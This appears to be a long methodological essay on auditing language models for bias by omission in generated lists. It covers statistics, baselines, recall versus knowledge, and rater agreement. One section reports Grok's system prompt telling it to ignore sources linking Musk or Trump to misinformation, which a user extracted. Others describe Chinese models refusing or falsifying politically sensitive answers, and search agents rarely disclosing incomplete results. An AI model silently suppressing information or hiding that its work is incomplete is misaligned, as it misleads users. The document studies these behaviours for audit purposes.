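Żatuchin's roster study had 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and ρ was 0.258 for whether an answer named an individual. The design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so they should be about 2.4 times as wide as intervals calculated without accounting for clustering.

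Correcting for clustering can change a conclusion. Żatuchin compared nine English prompts with their translations into Lithuanian or Estonian. The models named an individual in 37 percent of the answers to the English prompts and 16 percent of the answers to the translations. Treating all 360 answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.0000073, but correcting for clustering raised it to 0.074. The gap of 21 percentage points may well be real, but nine pairs of prompts are too few for us to be confident that it is.

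More runs can't make up for a shortage of prompts. As the number of answers per prompt grows, the effective number of answers rises toward a limit, which is the number of prompts divided by ρ. The table shows the effective number for different designs if ρ stayed at 0.258.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 407 |
| 120 | 40 | 4,800 | 434 |
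| 240 | 20 | 4,800 | 813 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 3.9 |

Doubling the runs adds 27 effective answers, while doubling the prompts adds 406. The exact figures wouldn't apply to an audit of one model, because Żatuchin's 20 answers per prompt came from four models with five runs each. The limit on what more runs can add applies to any audit in which ρ is above zero.

The correlation (ρ) can be much higher for other tasks. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge ten times whether each answer to a set of reasoning questions was correct. On the subset where about half of the answers were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would have carried no more than two independent judgments' worth. Asking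 one model to grade an answer ten times is therefore not equivalent to asking ten graders.

With few prompts, the usual corrections are also unreliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent of the time. A permutation test is safer for a small set. For his nine pairs, Żatuchin repeatedly flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random and counted how often the average gap was as large as the real one, which gave a p-value of 0.095.

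The correction differs when several models answer the same prompts. The evaluator should then compare the models prompt by prompt, because they can differ clearly even on a prompt that produces few names from all of them. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference between two models if their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Widening the interval for clustering as if each model had received different prompts would hide real differences.

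### Changing the wording

A new prompt can reword the same question or introduce a new subject. Wording alone can change a list considerably. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked two models with web search to recommend products. They measured the overlap between two sets of recommendations by dividing the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one. The table converts their results into the number of names that two lists of ten would share.

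| Comparison | Overlap | Shared names in two lists of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | 0.50 to 0.61 | 6.7 to 7.6 |
| Same request, reworded | 0.288 | 4.5 |
| Request with an added condition, such as a region | 0.135 | 2.4 |

More reasoning effort made almost no difference. The gap between rerunning and rewording may be somewhat exaggerated, because some pairs of wordings call for answers of different lengths. "Recommend a CRM" calls for one customer-management program, while "compare top CRMs" calls for several. Jack and colleagues, at the company Unusual, also measured reruns and rewordings on separate sets of prompts. Still, an evaluator who tests one wording can't assume that people who phrase the request differently see the same ministers.

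Different wordings of a prompt can produce different names without changing each party's share. One wording might produce five ministers from party A, and another might produce five other ministers from the same party. The evaluator should calculate the party gap for each wording and see how much it varies.

*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in test results into differences between items, between wordings of an item and between runs. The same division helps in planning an audit of lists. With T subjects, W wordings per subject and R runs per wording, the variance of the average is

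V(subject)/T + V(wording)/(T × W) + V(run)/(T × W × R)

Suppose party A's count has a variance of 1 between subjects, 0.5 between wordings and 1 between runs. If an evaluator collects 600 answers to one wording about one subject, the standard error is 1.2 names, which is too large to detect a gap of one name in the model's lists in general. Spreading the 600 answers over twenty subjects, with five wordings per subject and six runs per wording, reduces the standard error to 0.24. The subjects might include expenses fraud, illegal party funding and abuse of office. An evaluator interested only in corruption resignations can ignore the variance between subjects and spread the answers over more wordings.

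### List length and order

Chance matters less in longer lists. In random draws from the 60 ministers, party A's share has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points for a list of five, 14 for a list of ten and 6 for a list of 30. Espín-Noboa and Méndez used lists of 100 to test prompts that asked for a particular mix of people, because shorter lists couldn't give stable measurements.

However, a longer list leaves less room for a slant. A list of 50 has to include at least 26 of party A's ministers even if the model picks all of party B's first. A list of 60 has to match the register exactly. An evaluator who moves from 10 names to 50 may therefore find a smaller gap even though the model is no fairer. It is better to test the lengths people request and reduce the noise with more prompts.

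A list can also favour one party through its order. If party B's ministers take the first five places and party A's the last five, the count is equal, but someone who reads only the first three names sees no one from party A. If attention is proportional to 1/rank, party B gets 78 percent of it. A random ordering would give all of the first five places to one party less than 1 percent of the time, so a single list can provide evidence about order even though it provides little about composition. The evaluator still has to rule out innocent explanations, such as a chronological list in which party B's scandals happened earlier.

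### Testing many groups

An audit might check party, gender, region, age and religion, each in several categories. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real bias, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Testing each of the 60 ministers separately would produce three false alarms on average.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then counts the k smallest as significant. For five tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.045 and 0.30, four are significant without a correction, three under Benjamini-Hochberg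 and two under Holm. Holm makes more sense before a public accusation, and Benjamini-Hochberg is useful for choosing groups to study further.

Either correction works only if it covers every test the evaluator ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to all pairwise comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report. Each baseline also counts as a separate test, so an evaluator who tries five baselines and reports the one with the largest gap needs to correct for all five.

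### One baseline or several

Reporting several baselines lets readers see how much the verdict depends on the choice of baseline. Someone who distrusts newspapers can ignore the press baseline and still use the rest of the table. If all the baselines show bias in the same direction, that direction isn't in dispute. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend treating reference baselines as explicit design choices and avoiding claims based on a single score.

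Critics can reply that a table of baselines gives every campaigner something to quote. It may also suggest that all the baselines are equally good, even when there is strong evidence that the press coverage was slanted. Averaging the five gaps at the start of this section would be worse, because the result, 0.1 of a name too many for party A, looks almost perfectly fair without matching anyone's idea of what the list should contain.

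Better data won't remove the disagreement. Suppose a large, well-designed audit finds that party A gets 5.0 places on average, with a 95 percent interval from 4.7 to 5.3. The model then significantly under-lists party A by the population and reader baselines, significantly over-lists it by the press and severity baselines, and shows no sign of bias by the equal-numbers baseline. Chance could have explained all of these gaps in a single list, but in the larger audit only the choice of baseline is still open to dispute.

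The choice of baseline can change the verdict, which is a good reason to fix the main baseline before collecting any answers. An evaluator can write a rule that matches the baseline to the prompt, such as using severity when the prompt asks for "the worst corruption scandals" and population share when it asks for every minister who resigned. The plan should also name the controls, the wordings, the number of runs and the smallest gap that would matter. Without that last item, readers may take a small study's failure to find a gap as evidence that there is none. Żatuchin calculated that telling Grok and Perplexity apart in the roster study would have taken 7,375 answers from each, and the study had 600. The study could reliably detect a gender gap only if it was about 25 percentage points or more, so it reports no result on gender.

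The main argument against fixing a standard in advance is that the choice may turn out to be a mistake, as Żatuchin's roster did. But if evaluators may change the plan, they can also change it because they dislike the result. Żatuchin's switch to a different main measure is easier to trust because the study reports both results. Other evaluators can also publish the planned result next to the revised one and explain the change.

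Fixing the baseline early doesn't prevent a biased choice. Anyone who knows that newspapers gave party B's scandals more space can predict that a press baseline will make a list full of party B's ministers look unbiased. Supporters of both parties should therefore have a chance to object to the plan before the model produces any lists.

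## Whether the model did not know a case, failed to produce it or withheld it

One of party B's ministers stole 25 million and appears in none of 1,000 answers. This omission could have any of four causes. The model may have no information about the minister. It may have the information but fail to enumerate, that is, to produce every case it could identify. It may tend to name the most typical cases, so better-known ministers take all ten places. Or its developer may have suppressed the name through training, an instruction or a filter.

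Sceptics argue that most gaps in lists reflect limited ability rather than slant. Models also make incomplete lists of theorems and diseases, where nobody has a political motive, so a missing minister is poor evidence of partisanship. The usual reply is that the gaps mislead readers whatever their cause. Someone who sees eight names from party A and two from party B gets the same impression of the country whether a filter removed names or the model failed to recall them.

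The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about whether the lists are biased and the other about why. Bias by omission is a systematic tendency and doesn't require intent. If poor recall affects both parties equally, the lists are incomplete but the parties' shares stay about right. If it affects party B more, the lists are biased. The cause still matters for deciding who is responsible and what would help. More training text about party B's ministers might fix a lack of knowledge, but it wouldn't remove an instruction to leave them out.

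### Facts that models store but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to that fact in the article and checked whether it could supply the missing detail. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two of these asked about the fact in reverse, for example which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

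The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent. Reasoning, in which a model generates intermediate text before its answer, cut the failures to 11 or 12 percent.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but it directly recalled them much less often. It had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the obscure ones.

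Reverse questions were harder too, though the models could pick the right answer from several choices just as well. Enumeration prompts probably resemble reverse questions, because a minister's name usually comes before the resignation in an article, whereas the prompt mentions resignations and the model must supply the names.

These figures somewhat overstate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. The facts also came from Wikipedia, and a model may know nothing about a massacre that has no article. Even so, the results suggest that an evaluator shouldn't assume ignorance when a strong model omits a reasonably well-documented case.

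Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, reached a similar conclusion by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer (a word or part of one) and letting them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The hint reveals part of the answer, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model had stored it. But random tokens lowered accuracy, and the models could answer most of the corrected questions without a hint when they reasoned first.

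### Judging is easier than listing

Recognising that a case belongs in a category is a different task from producing all the cases that do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared the two using F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ten correct names from the 60 ministers score only 0.29, so F1 suits requests for a complete list.

In the main experiment, each of 240 items contained 15 English words and a simple rule, such as having a double letter. The models either listed all the words that fitted the rule or judged the words one at a time. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The gap between the two tasks narrowed from 0.34 to 0.29.

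Ignorance can't explain this gap, because the prompt contained every candidate and the rules required almost no knowledge. When the researchers asked the three smaller models to write the rule as a short program, the programs picked out the right words with an F1 of 0.98 or higher. Training models to give short answers doesn't explain it either, because a 7-billion-parameter model given the same prompt scored 0.384 before such training and 0.382 after it.

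Copying errors explain some of the smallest model's difficulty, since 42 percent of the words it listed weren't among the 15 in the prompt. Replacing the free list with a checkbox for each word improved the listing scores, but they remained 0.23 to 0.30 below the judging scores.

#### When reasoning helps

Those tests ran without reasoning, and adding it changed the result for stronger models. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing. With a low level of reasoning, it scored 0.98 for both, and the remaining difference of 0.008 was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues explain that reasoning lets the model apply the rule to each word before it answers, so listing becomes a series of judgments.

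The improvement was less reliable when no compact rule defined the correct answers. In one such task, the models wrote tests for computer programs from a prose description, and the researchers checked whether the tests accepted correct programs and rejected wrong ones. Reasoning reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

Contested categories often lack a simple rule for what belongs in them. People disagree about whether a riot that soldiers fired on was a massacre, or whether a minister who resigned during an inquiry resigned "over corruption". Even with a precise rule, the model could use reasoning only to check the cases it had already thought of, and would have to find the others some other way.

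Another of Chen and colleagues' tests is closer to this situation, because they asked models for every word with a given meaning without supplying candidates. The largest Qwen2.5 model found 58 percent of the words in the reference dictionary, up from 23 percent for the smallest. They didn't test whether reasoning would help on this task. Pooling ten varied answers doesn't reliably fix omissions, since in a separate experiment the pool never contained more than 55 percent of the correct items. Review may not help much either, because reviewers rarely notice when someone has deliberately removed entries.

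For categories with only a few members, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) offers a useful measure of incomplete listing. It describes a test of whether models can recall all the verified accounts of a little-known fact, and sorts the answers into complete, partial and failed. Conditional completeness is

K = complete / (complete + partial)

Suppose three ministers resigned in a certain year. If 20 of 100 answers name all three, 60 name one or two and 20 fail, K is 20 out of 80, or 0.25. An answer fails if it contains an error or no correct name. K leaves out failed answers, so it separates omission from fabrication and total ignorance.

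### Lists made with search

A model with search tools doesn't have to rely on memory, but it still has to find every case. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) built ten tasks from collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents. In each task, an agent, a model that can run programs and search files, had to find every document that met a condition, such as all the medical papers reporting a particular drug reaction. About one document in twenty qualified.

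Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average F1 of 0.64. The three agents scored 0.93 to 0.94 when they only had to classify small samples, but half of the documents in those samples qualified, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. An agent that correctly judged 94 percent of the qualifying documents and 94 percent of the others would score 0.94 on such a sample. If only one document in twenty qualified, the same agent would score 0.61, even if it read every document.

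Recall doesn't depend on that proportion, and it was also incomplete. Opus 5.5 found 82 percent of the qualifying documents, GPT-6-Astra 70 percent and GPT-6.1-Sol 63 percent. As the collections grew from 10 to 100 percent of their full size, the average recall of the two OpenAI agents fell from 80 and 84 percent to 48 and 53 percent.

The OpenAI agents usually read a small sample and wrote search rules based on it, so they never opened most of the documents. Opus divided the work among many smaller models, which raised recall but cost about nine times as much as GPT-6.1-Sol. Search rules like those the OpenAI agents wrote could easily slant a list of scandals. If newspapers friendly to party B write "irregularities" where others write "corruption", a search for "corruption" will miss more of B's cases.

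Readers would be less misled if agents said that their searches were incomplete. The OpenAI agents' final messages said so in 16 of 200 runs. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus said that its results might be incomplete.

Other benchmarks ask agents to search the web. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) calls the difficulty of collecting full answer sets the "comprehensiveness gap" and emphasises that agents must decide when to stop without being told they have finished. *WideSearch* (2025) found that inadequate recall was the main bottleneck and that agents tended to give up after one failed search.

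These benchmarks need categories that someone has already listed in full. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark, requires each category to be a closed set with an authoritative complete list, with a target size of 8 to 40 members. Disputed massacres would rarely qualify, and they may be harder to enumerate than any category in the benchmark.

### The habit of naming typical cases

A model that could list all 60 ministers might still name the same few whenever someone asks for ten. Frequent mentions of those few in training text encourage this. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that models' judgments of popularity followed how often entities were mentioned in training text, and did so especially closely when the models compared entities with each other. Choosing ten ministers from many also involves comparing them, at least implicitly.

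Later training may strengthen the habit. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically prefer familiar text. They call this preference "typicality bias" and identify it as a cause of mode collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety. Raters might also prefer a list of ministers they have heard of, but that would need a separate test.

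Naming typical cases doesn't skew the balance between the parties if their ministers are equally famous, but it produces a partisan slant if one party's scandals got more attention. Under the importance view, the evaluator then has to ask whether the extra attention was deserved.

The habit of favouring familiar cases is hard to distinguish from suppression by training, since both can result from what raters reward. If raters consistently marked down answers that mentioned one party's scandals, the model would learn to avoid them, and it might then seem only to be favouring familiar cases. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can compare equally famous scandals from different parties.

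### The Grok instruction

In at least one well-documented case, a chatbot's instructions told it to suppress information. In February 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was. According to eWeek, the user also asked Grok to print its instructions, which included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

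xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction Grok printed was real. The printout alone would be weak evidence, because a model can make up instructions it never received. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He said that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved.

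The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the directive was one of Grok's search instructions. It required Grok to ignore certain sources but did not forbid it to name Musk or Trump. Grok could still have named either man from memory, but the instruction removed the sources most likely to support naming them. An instruction about sources can therefore slant a list even if it doesn't mention lists.

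None of these accounts measures how much Grok's answers changed. To measure this, an evaluator would need to run the same prompt many times with and without the instruction and compare how often the answers named Musk and Trump. Users could discover this instruction because xAI left Grok's prompts open to inspection, but they could not have found a preference produced by training that way.

### Inferring suppression from a pattern

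Without a confirmation like Babuschkin's, outsiders have to infer suppression from how a model behaves. Pan and Xu (2026) give a good example of doing this cautiously in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events the government had censored on social media, Chinese Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and subjects of Human Rights Watch reports. They tested all the models in Chinese and all except Ernie Bot in English.

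The table shows how often the models refused to answer in Chinese.

| Model | Developed in | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.23% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0 to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. Some answers avoided the subject or disputed the question. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

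Pan and Xu then considered explanations other than compliance with China's rules on AI content. If Chinese-language training text were responsible, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and other models. If weaker technology or different market demands were responsible, the Chinese models should also do badly on harmless subjects. But on 30 less sensitive topics among the 145, the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller.

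ChatGLM's low refusal rate also fits the regulatory explanation, since the researchers tested a version released before the rules took effect on August 15, 2023. But they note that the model's academic origins could explain the difference too.

The researchers describe their study as observational and say it doesn't show that regulation caused the models' behaviour. Training text and engineering choices may explain part of the gap. They also didn't study the effect of wording, and they tested the models through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the public apps.

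The control topics can't rule out ignorance limited to sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu point out that censorship has left some events largely absent from Chinese text, so a model could answer questions about ordinary topics well and still know little about a suppressed protest. The false answer about Liu could come from either ignorance or avoidance. Frequent refusals are stronger evidence of restriction, although the researchers' list of refusal phrases included "I don't know", which could also indicate ignorance.

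Pan and Xu tested single questions, not lists, so their refusal rates don't measure how often models omit a sensitive case from a list without saying so. An evaluator could adapt the design by choosing sensitive and less sensitive protests of similar size and fame, then asking several models for lists in two languages. If the Chinese models alone omitted the sensitive protests more often, a general weakness at listing probably wouldn't explain the difference.

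### Measuring recognition with NameRank

An evaluator needs a recognition test to separate ignorance from the other causes. This is a direct question that checks whether a model knows a case it did not list. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, developed one called NameRank. They gave 36 models a person's name and a short description, such as the person's job and field, and asked what each model knew. They told the models to answer "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name.

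Another model graded the answers. It gave credit only if an answer contained a specific, correct fact that was hard to guess and didn't follow from the description. The score is

NameRank = models that recognise the name / 36

Answers about invented people scored 0.02 or less, so fluent guessing earned almost no credit. To audit one model, the evaluator can ask the question repeatedly and use the share of answers that earn credit. The description of the person should not mention corruption. It could say, for example, that the person was transport minister in the 1990s.

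Li and Shi scored 4,685 people, products and other entities. Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, ordinary working researchers 0.40, and well-known machine learning methods 0.92. Differences between entities explained 56 percent of the variation in the verdicts, compared with 9 percent for differences between models, so models tend to recognise the same names.

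Gaps in a model's knowledge can also be biased. Computer science faculty had average scores of 0.64 in the United States, 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Some of this difference may reflect research output, but faculty at MIT and Berkeley also scored higher than those at two other American universities with similar citation counts. This supports the reply to the sceptics, because a list limited to scientists the model recognises would favour some countries and universities even if the model withheld nothing.

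Recognition of news events depended more on peak attention than on its duration. In a sample of 258 events from 2021 to 2023, peak attention explained 34 percent of the variation in recognition, and duration added only 4.5 percentage points. A model may therefore recognise a massacre that dominated the news for a week more readily than killings that drew the same total attention over a year.

Asking a model to rate its own knowledge is a poor substitute for testing that knowledge. When models were asked which of two names they recognised better, they tended to choose the more famous one, and their choices had almost no relation to how well they recognised the names when tested.

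A model can recognise a minister without knowing about the resignation. For example, it could get credit for naming the minister's old football club. NameRank scores also depend on the wording of the question, so the evaluator should compare ministers only within the same run.

### A diagnostic sequence

The evaluator can run six tests for each missing minister. Each test needs a new conversation, because naming a minister in one question can prompt the model to include that minister in its next answer.

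| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition test: ask what the model knows about the minister | The model isn't ignorant of the person | Ignorance is likely, unless the model refuses or evades |
| Membership question: ask whether the minister resigned over corruption | The model can identify the case, so the problem lies in listing it | The model may not know why the minister resigned, or may be withholding it |
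| More items: ask for 30 names, or all of them | The minister lost a place to more typical cases | The model may be unable to enumerate the case, or may be suppressing it |
| Narrower prompt: ask for transport ministers who resigned over corruption in the 1990s | The original prompt was too broad to bring the minister to mind | Suppression becomes more plausible if the model passed the first two tests |
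| Another language: repeat the original prompt in translation | Training text or restrictions may differ between languages | The cause isn't specific to the first language |
| Other models: give them the original prompt | The cause is probably specific to the first model | The case may be obscure, or the models may share a slant in their training text |

The membership question needs decoys, such as ministers who left office because of illness. Otherwise, a model that always answered yes would appear to know every case. The evaluator should also repeat each question, since a minister who appears in only one list out of 30 shouldn't count as a pass.

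Li and Shi repeated their test in Chinese for 240 entities, and no group's average recognition changed by more than 0.04. If a minister appears only in the Chinese lists, a failure to recognize the name in the other language probably isn't the reason, though the averages could hide exceptions. Testing recognition of that minister separately in each language would show whether this is one.

If a model passes the first two tests for a minister and fails the rest, it still may not be suppressing that minister. Calderon and colleagues found that models could not recall some stored facts even with reasoning, and those facts had no obvious political importance. The evaluator should therefore run the same sequence of tests on matched ministers from party A. Suppression becomes a better explanation if the model can identify ministers from both parties equally well but repeatedly omits or refuses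 to discuss only those from party B.

Two further comparisons can show where suppression entered. If a minister appears through the developer interface but not in the public app, the app's instructions or filters are a likely cause. For an open model, the evaluator can compare versions from before and after the final training. If a minister appears only in the earlier version, the final training probably caused the omission, although a stronger preference for typical cases could have the same effect.

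#### How much of a gap comes from ignorance

Recognition tests can also divide a party gap into two parts. For answers that contain only ministers the model recognises,

P(listed) = P(recognised) × P(listed, if recognised)

Suppose a model recognises 30 of party A's 36 ministers and 12 of party B's 24, and its ten-name lists average 7.5 names from A and 2.5 from B.

| | Party A | Party B | A divided by B |
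|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 83% | 50% | 1.67 |
| Listed, if recognised | 25% | 21% | 1.20 |
| Listed | 21% | 10% | 2.00 |

In this example, party A's ministers are twice as likely to appear as party B's. Most of that difference comes from recognition, since the ratio would be only 1.2 if the model recognised the same share of each party's ministers. The sceptics would be largely right about the cause, but the lists would still contain 1.5 fewer of party B's ministers than the population baseline.

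An evaluator who tested only ministers the model recognised would miss most of that shortfall. This restricted comparison is useful for finding out whether the developer added a slant, while the full comparison is useful for measuring what readers see.

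## How far raters agree on what belongs and what is missing

Even when an evaluator knows why a model left out a minister, someone still has to judge whether the minister belonged on the list. If two careful raters disagree about the same list, the audit's result depends on which raters the evaluator recruited.

### Three judgements in one question

Audits often ask raters something like "Does this answer omit anything important?" Suppose the omitted case is a deputy minister from party B who took 2 million from a housing fund and resigned during the inquiry, before any verdict. One rater may answer no because they don't think this counts as a resignation over corruption. Another may accept that it counts but consider it too different from the listed cases, which all ended in convictions. A third may find it similar enough but not think it deserves one of the list's ten places. A rater who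 has never heard of the deputy minister will also answer no.

The evaluator can separate these reasons only by asking separate questions.

| Judgement | What the rater needs | Why raters may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case meet the membership rule? | The rule and the facts of the case | Vague wording or disputed facts |
| Is it comparable to the cases listed? | The facts of both cases | Different views of which similarities matter |
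| Does leaving it out matter? | All the other candidates, the length of the list and the user's request | Values, politics and guesses about what the user wants |

Raters will probably agree most about whether an example belongs on the list, because a written rule settles most cases, and least about whether an omission matters. Two people can accept every fact about the deputy minister and still disagree about whether a theft from a housing fund is worse than a larger theft from a road budget. Better instructions can clarify what "resigned over corruption" means, but they can't resolve a disagreement about which theft is worse.

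The evaluator should calculate agreement about importance only for cases that both raters accept as qualifying. Otherwise, a dispute about the membership rule also counts as a dispute about importance.

### Why 88 percent agreement can be poor

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects that share for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

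Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters apply the membership rule to 50 doubtful cases. They then look at the 50 ministers missing from a ten-name list and decide which omissions matter.

| Question | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
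|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case qualify? | 22 | 6 | 22 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Does the omission matter? | 2 | 6 | 42 | 88% | 0.33 |

On membership, each rater says yes to half of the cases, so chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement. On omissions, each rater flags only five ministers out of 50. The chance agreement is then

p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Two people who each picked five ministers at random would agree 82 percent of the time, mostly about the ministers that neither picked.

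Kappa can also make modest raw agreement look better. The two people who labelled researchers' ethnicity in the six-discipline audit agreed on only 64 percent of names, but their kappa was 0.49. They had several categories to choose from, so they would have agreed by chance less than a third of the time.

Kappa tends to be lower when one answer is rare, as its critics point out, so a kappa of 0.33 doesn't prove that the raters were less careful about omissions than about membership. An audit of omissions depends on the rare yes answers, so it helps to report agreement on them separately, as twice the number of shared yes answers divided by all yes answers from both raters. In the example that is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent, while the same calculation for no answers gives 93 percent. Fifty cases are also too few to estimate kappa precisely when yes is rare. The approximate 95 percent interval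 is −0.2 to 0.8 for omissions, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for membership.

A similar gap between raw agreement and kappa appears in a real system. Chen and colleagues describe a school-assessment service in which a commercial grader checked questions written by language models. When the grader rechecked fill-in-the-blank questions, which need a complete list of acceptable answers, it again passed 96 percent of those it had passed before, but again failed only 25 percent of those it had failed. Since 96.5 percent of the questions passed, those rates imply a raw agreement of 93 percent and a kappa of about 0.17.

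Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem through disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the cases. For the omissions, D_o is 6/50, or 0.12. The 100 ratings contain 10 yes answers and 90 no answers, so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability

D_e = 2 × 10 × 90 / (100 × 99) = 0.182

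and alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when there are more than two raters or when some raters skip cases. It can also treat a three-point difference on a scale as worse than a one-point difference. A weighted version of kappa does this for two raters.

### When both sides see bias against themselves

Neither statistic distinguishes careless raters from raters who disagree for a reason. On political subjects, the reason is often which side the rater supports. Vallone, Ross and Lepper demonstrated this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*. In 1982, they showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre of civilians by militiamen in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Much of the coverage concerned Israel's responsibility.

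Sixty-eight of the students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of Israel), with 5 meaning fair.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel, from 1 to 9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
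| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought that the same broadcasts favoured the other side, which is the hostile media effect. The students differed partly in what they believed they had seen, and the two sides gave very different estimates of how many references were favourable. They also applied different standards. When the researchers statistically controlled for perceived content, the two sides still disagreed about whether it was fair.

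One question came close to asking about bias by omission. It asked the students to consider all the positive and negative information the editors could have used. Each side thought the editors had made the stronger case for the other side. The students couldn't see the unused material, so they had to compare the broadcasts with their own idea of it.

Hiring better-informed raters may not help. In both partisan groups, students who rated their own knowledge more highly saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. Vallone and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable viewers can think of more things the coverage should have included. Neutral raters aren't an obvious solution either. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, but the researchers caution against treating the neutral answers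 as correct, because American opinion generally favoured Israel at the time and the more knowledgeable neutral students gave ratings about halfway between the two sides.

The effect doesn't always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 160 voters, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Of those who saw bias, 89 percent thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, when few participants still felt strongly, they showed no general tendency to see hostile bias in particular articles.

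The best guide to the typical size of the effect is a preregistered meta-analysis by Krismer (2020), *The Hostile Media Effect*, which combined 46 results from 23 studies. The opposing groups' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.93. At that average, the ratings of two randomly chosen partisans, one from each side, would differ in the expected direction about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Krismer criticises an earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim for its statistical methods and for mixing experiments with general surveys. But the correlation of 0.296 in that earlier analysis converts to about 0.62 standard deviations if the two groups are equally large, so these choices seem to have made little difference.

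The Stanford difference was much larger, at about 2.3 standard deviations based on the published test statistic. Evaluators of lists about a current war may see a difference closer to that than to the average. These studies used news reports and similar material. A list of ten names has less wording for raters to object to, but it also gives them less information about what the model could have included, which leaves more room for each side's assumptions.

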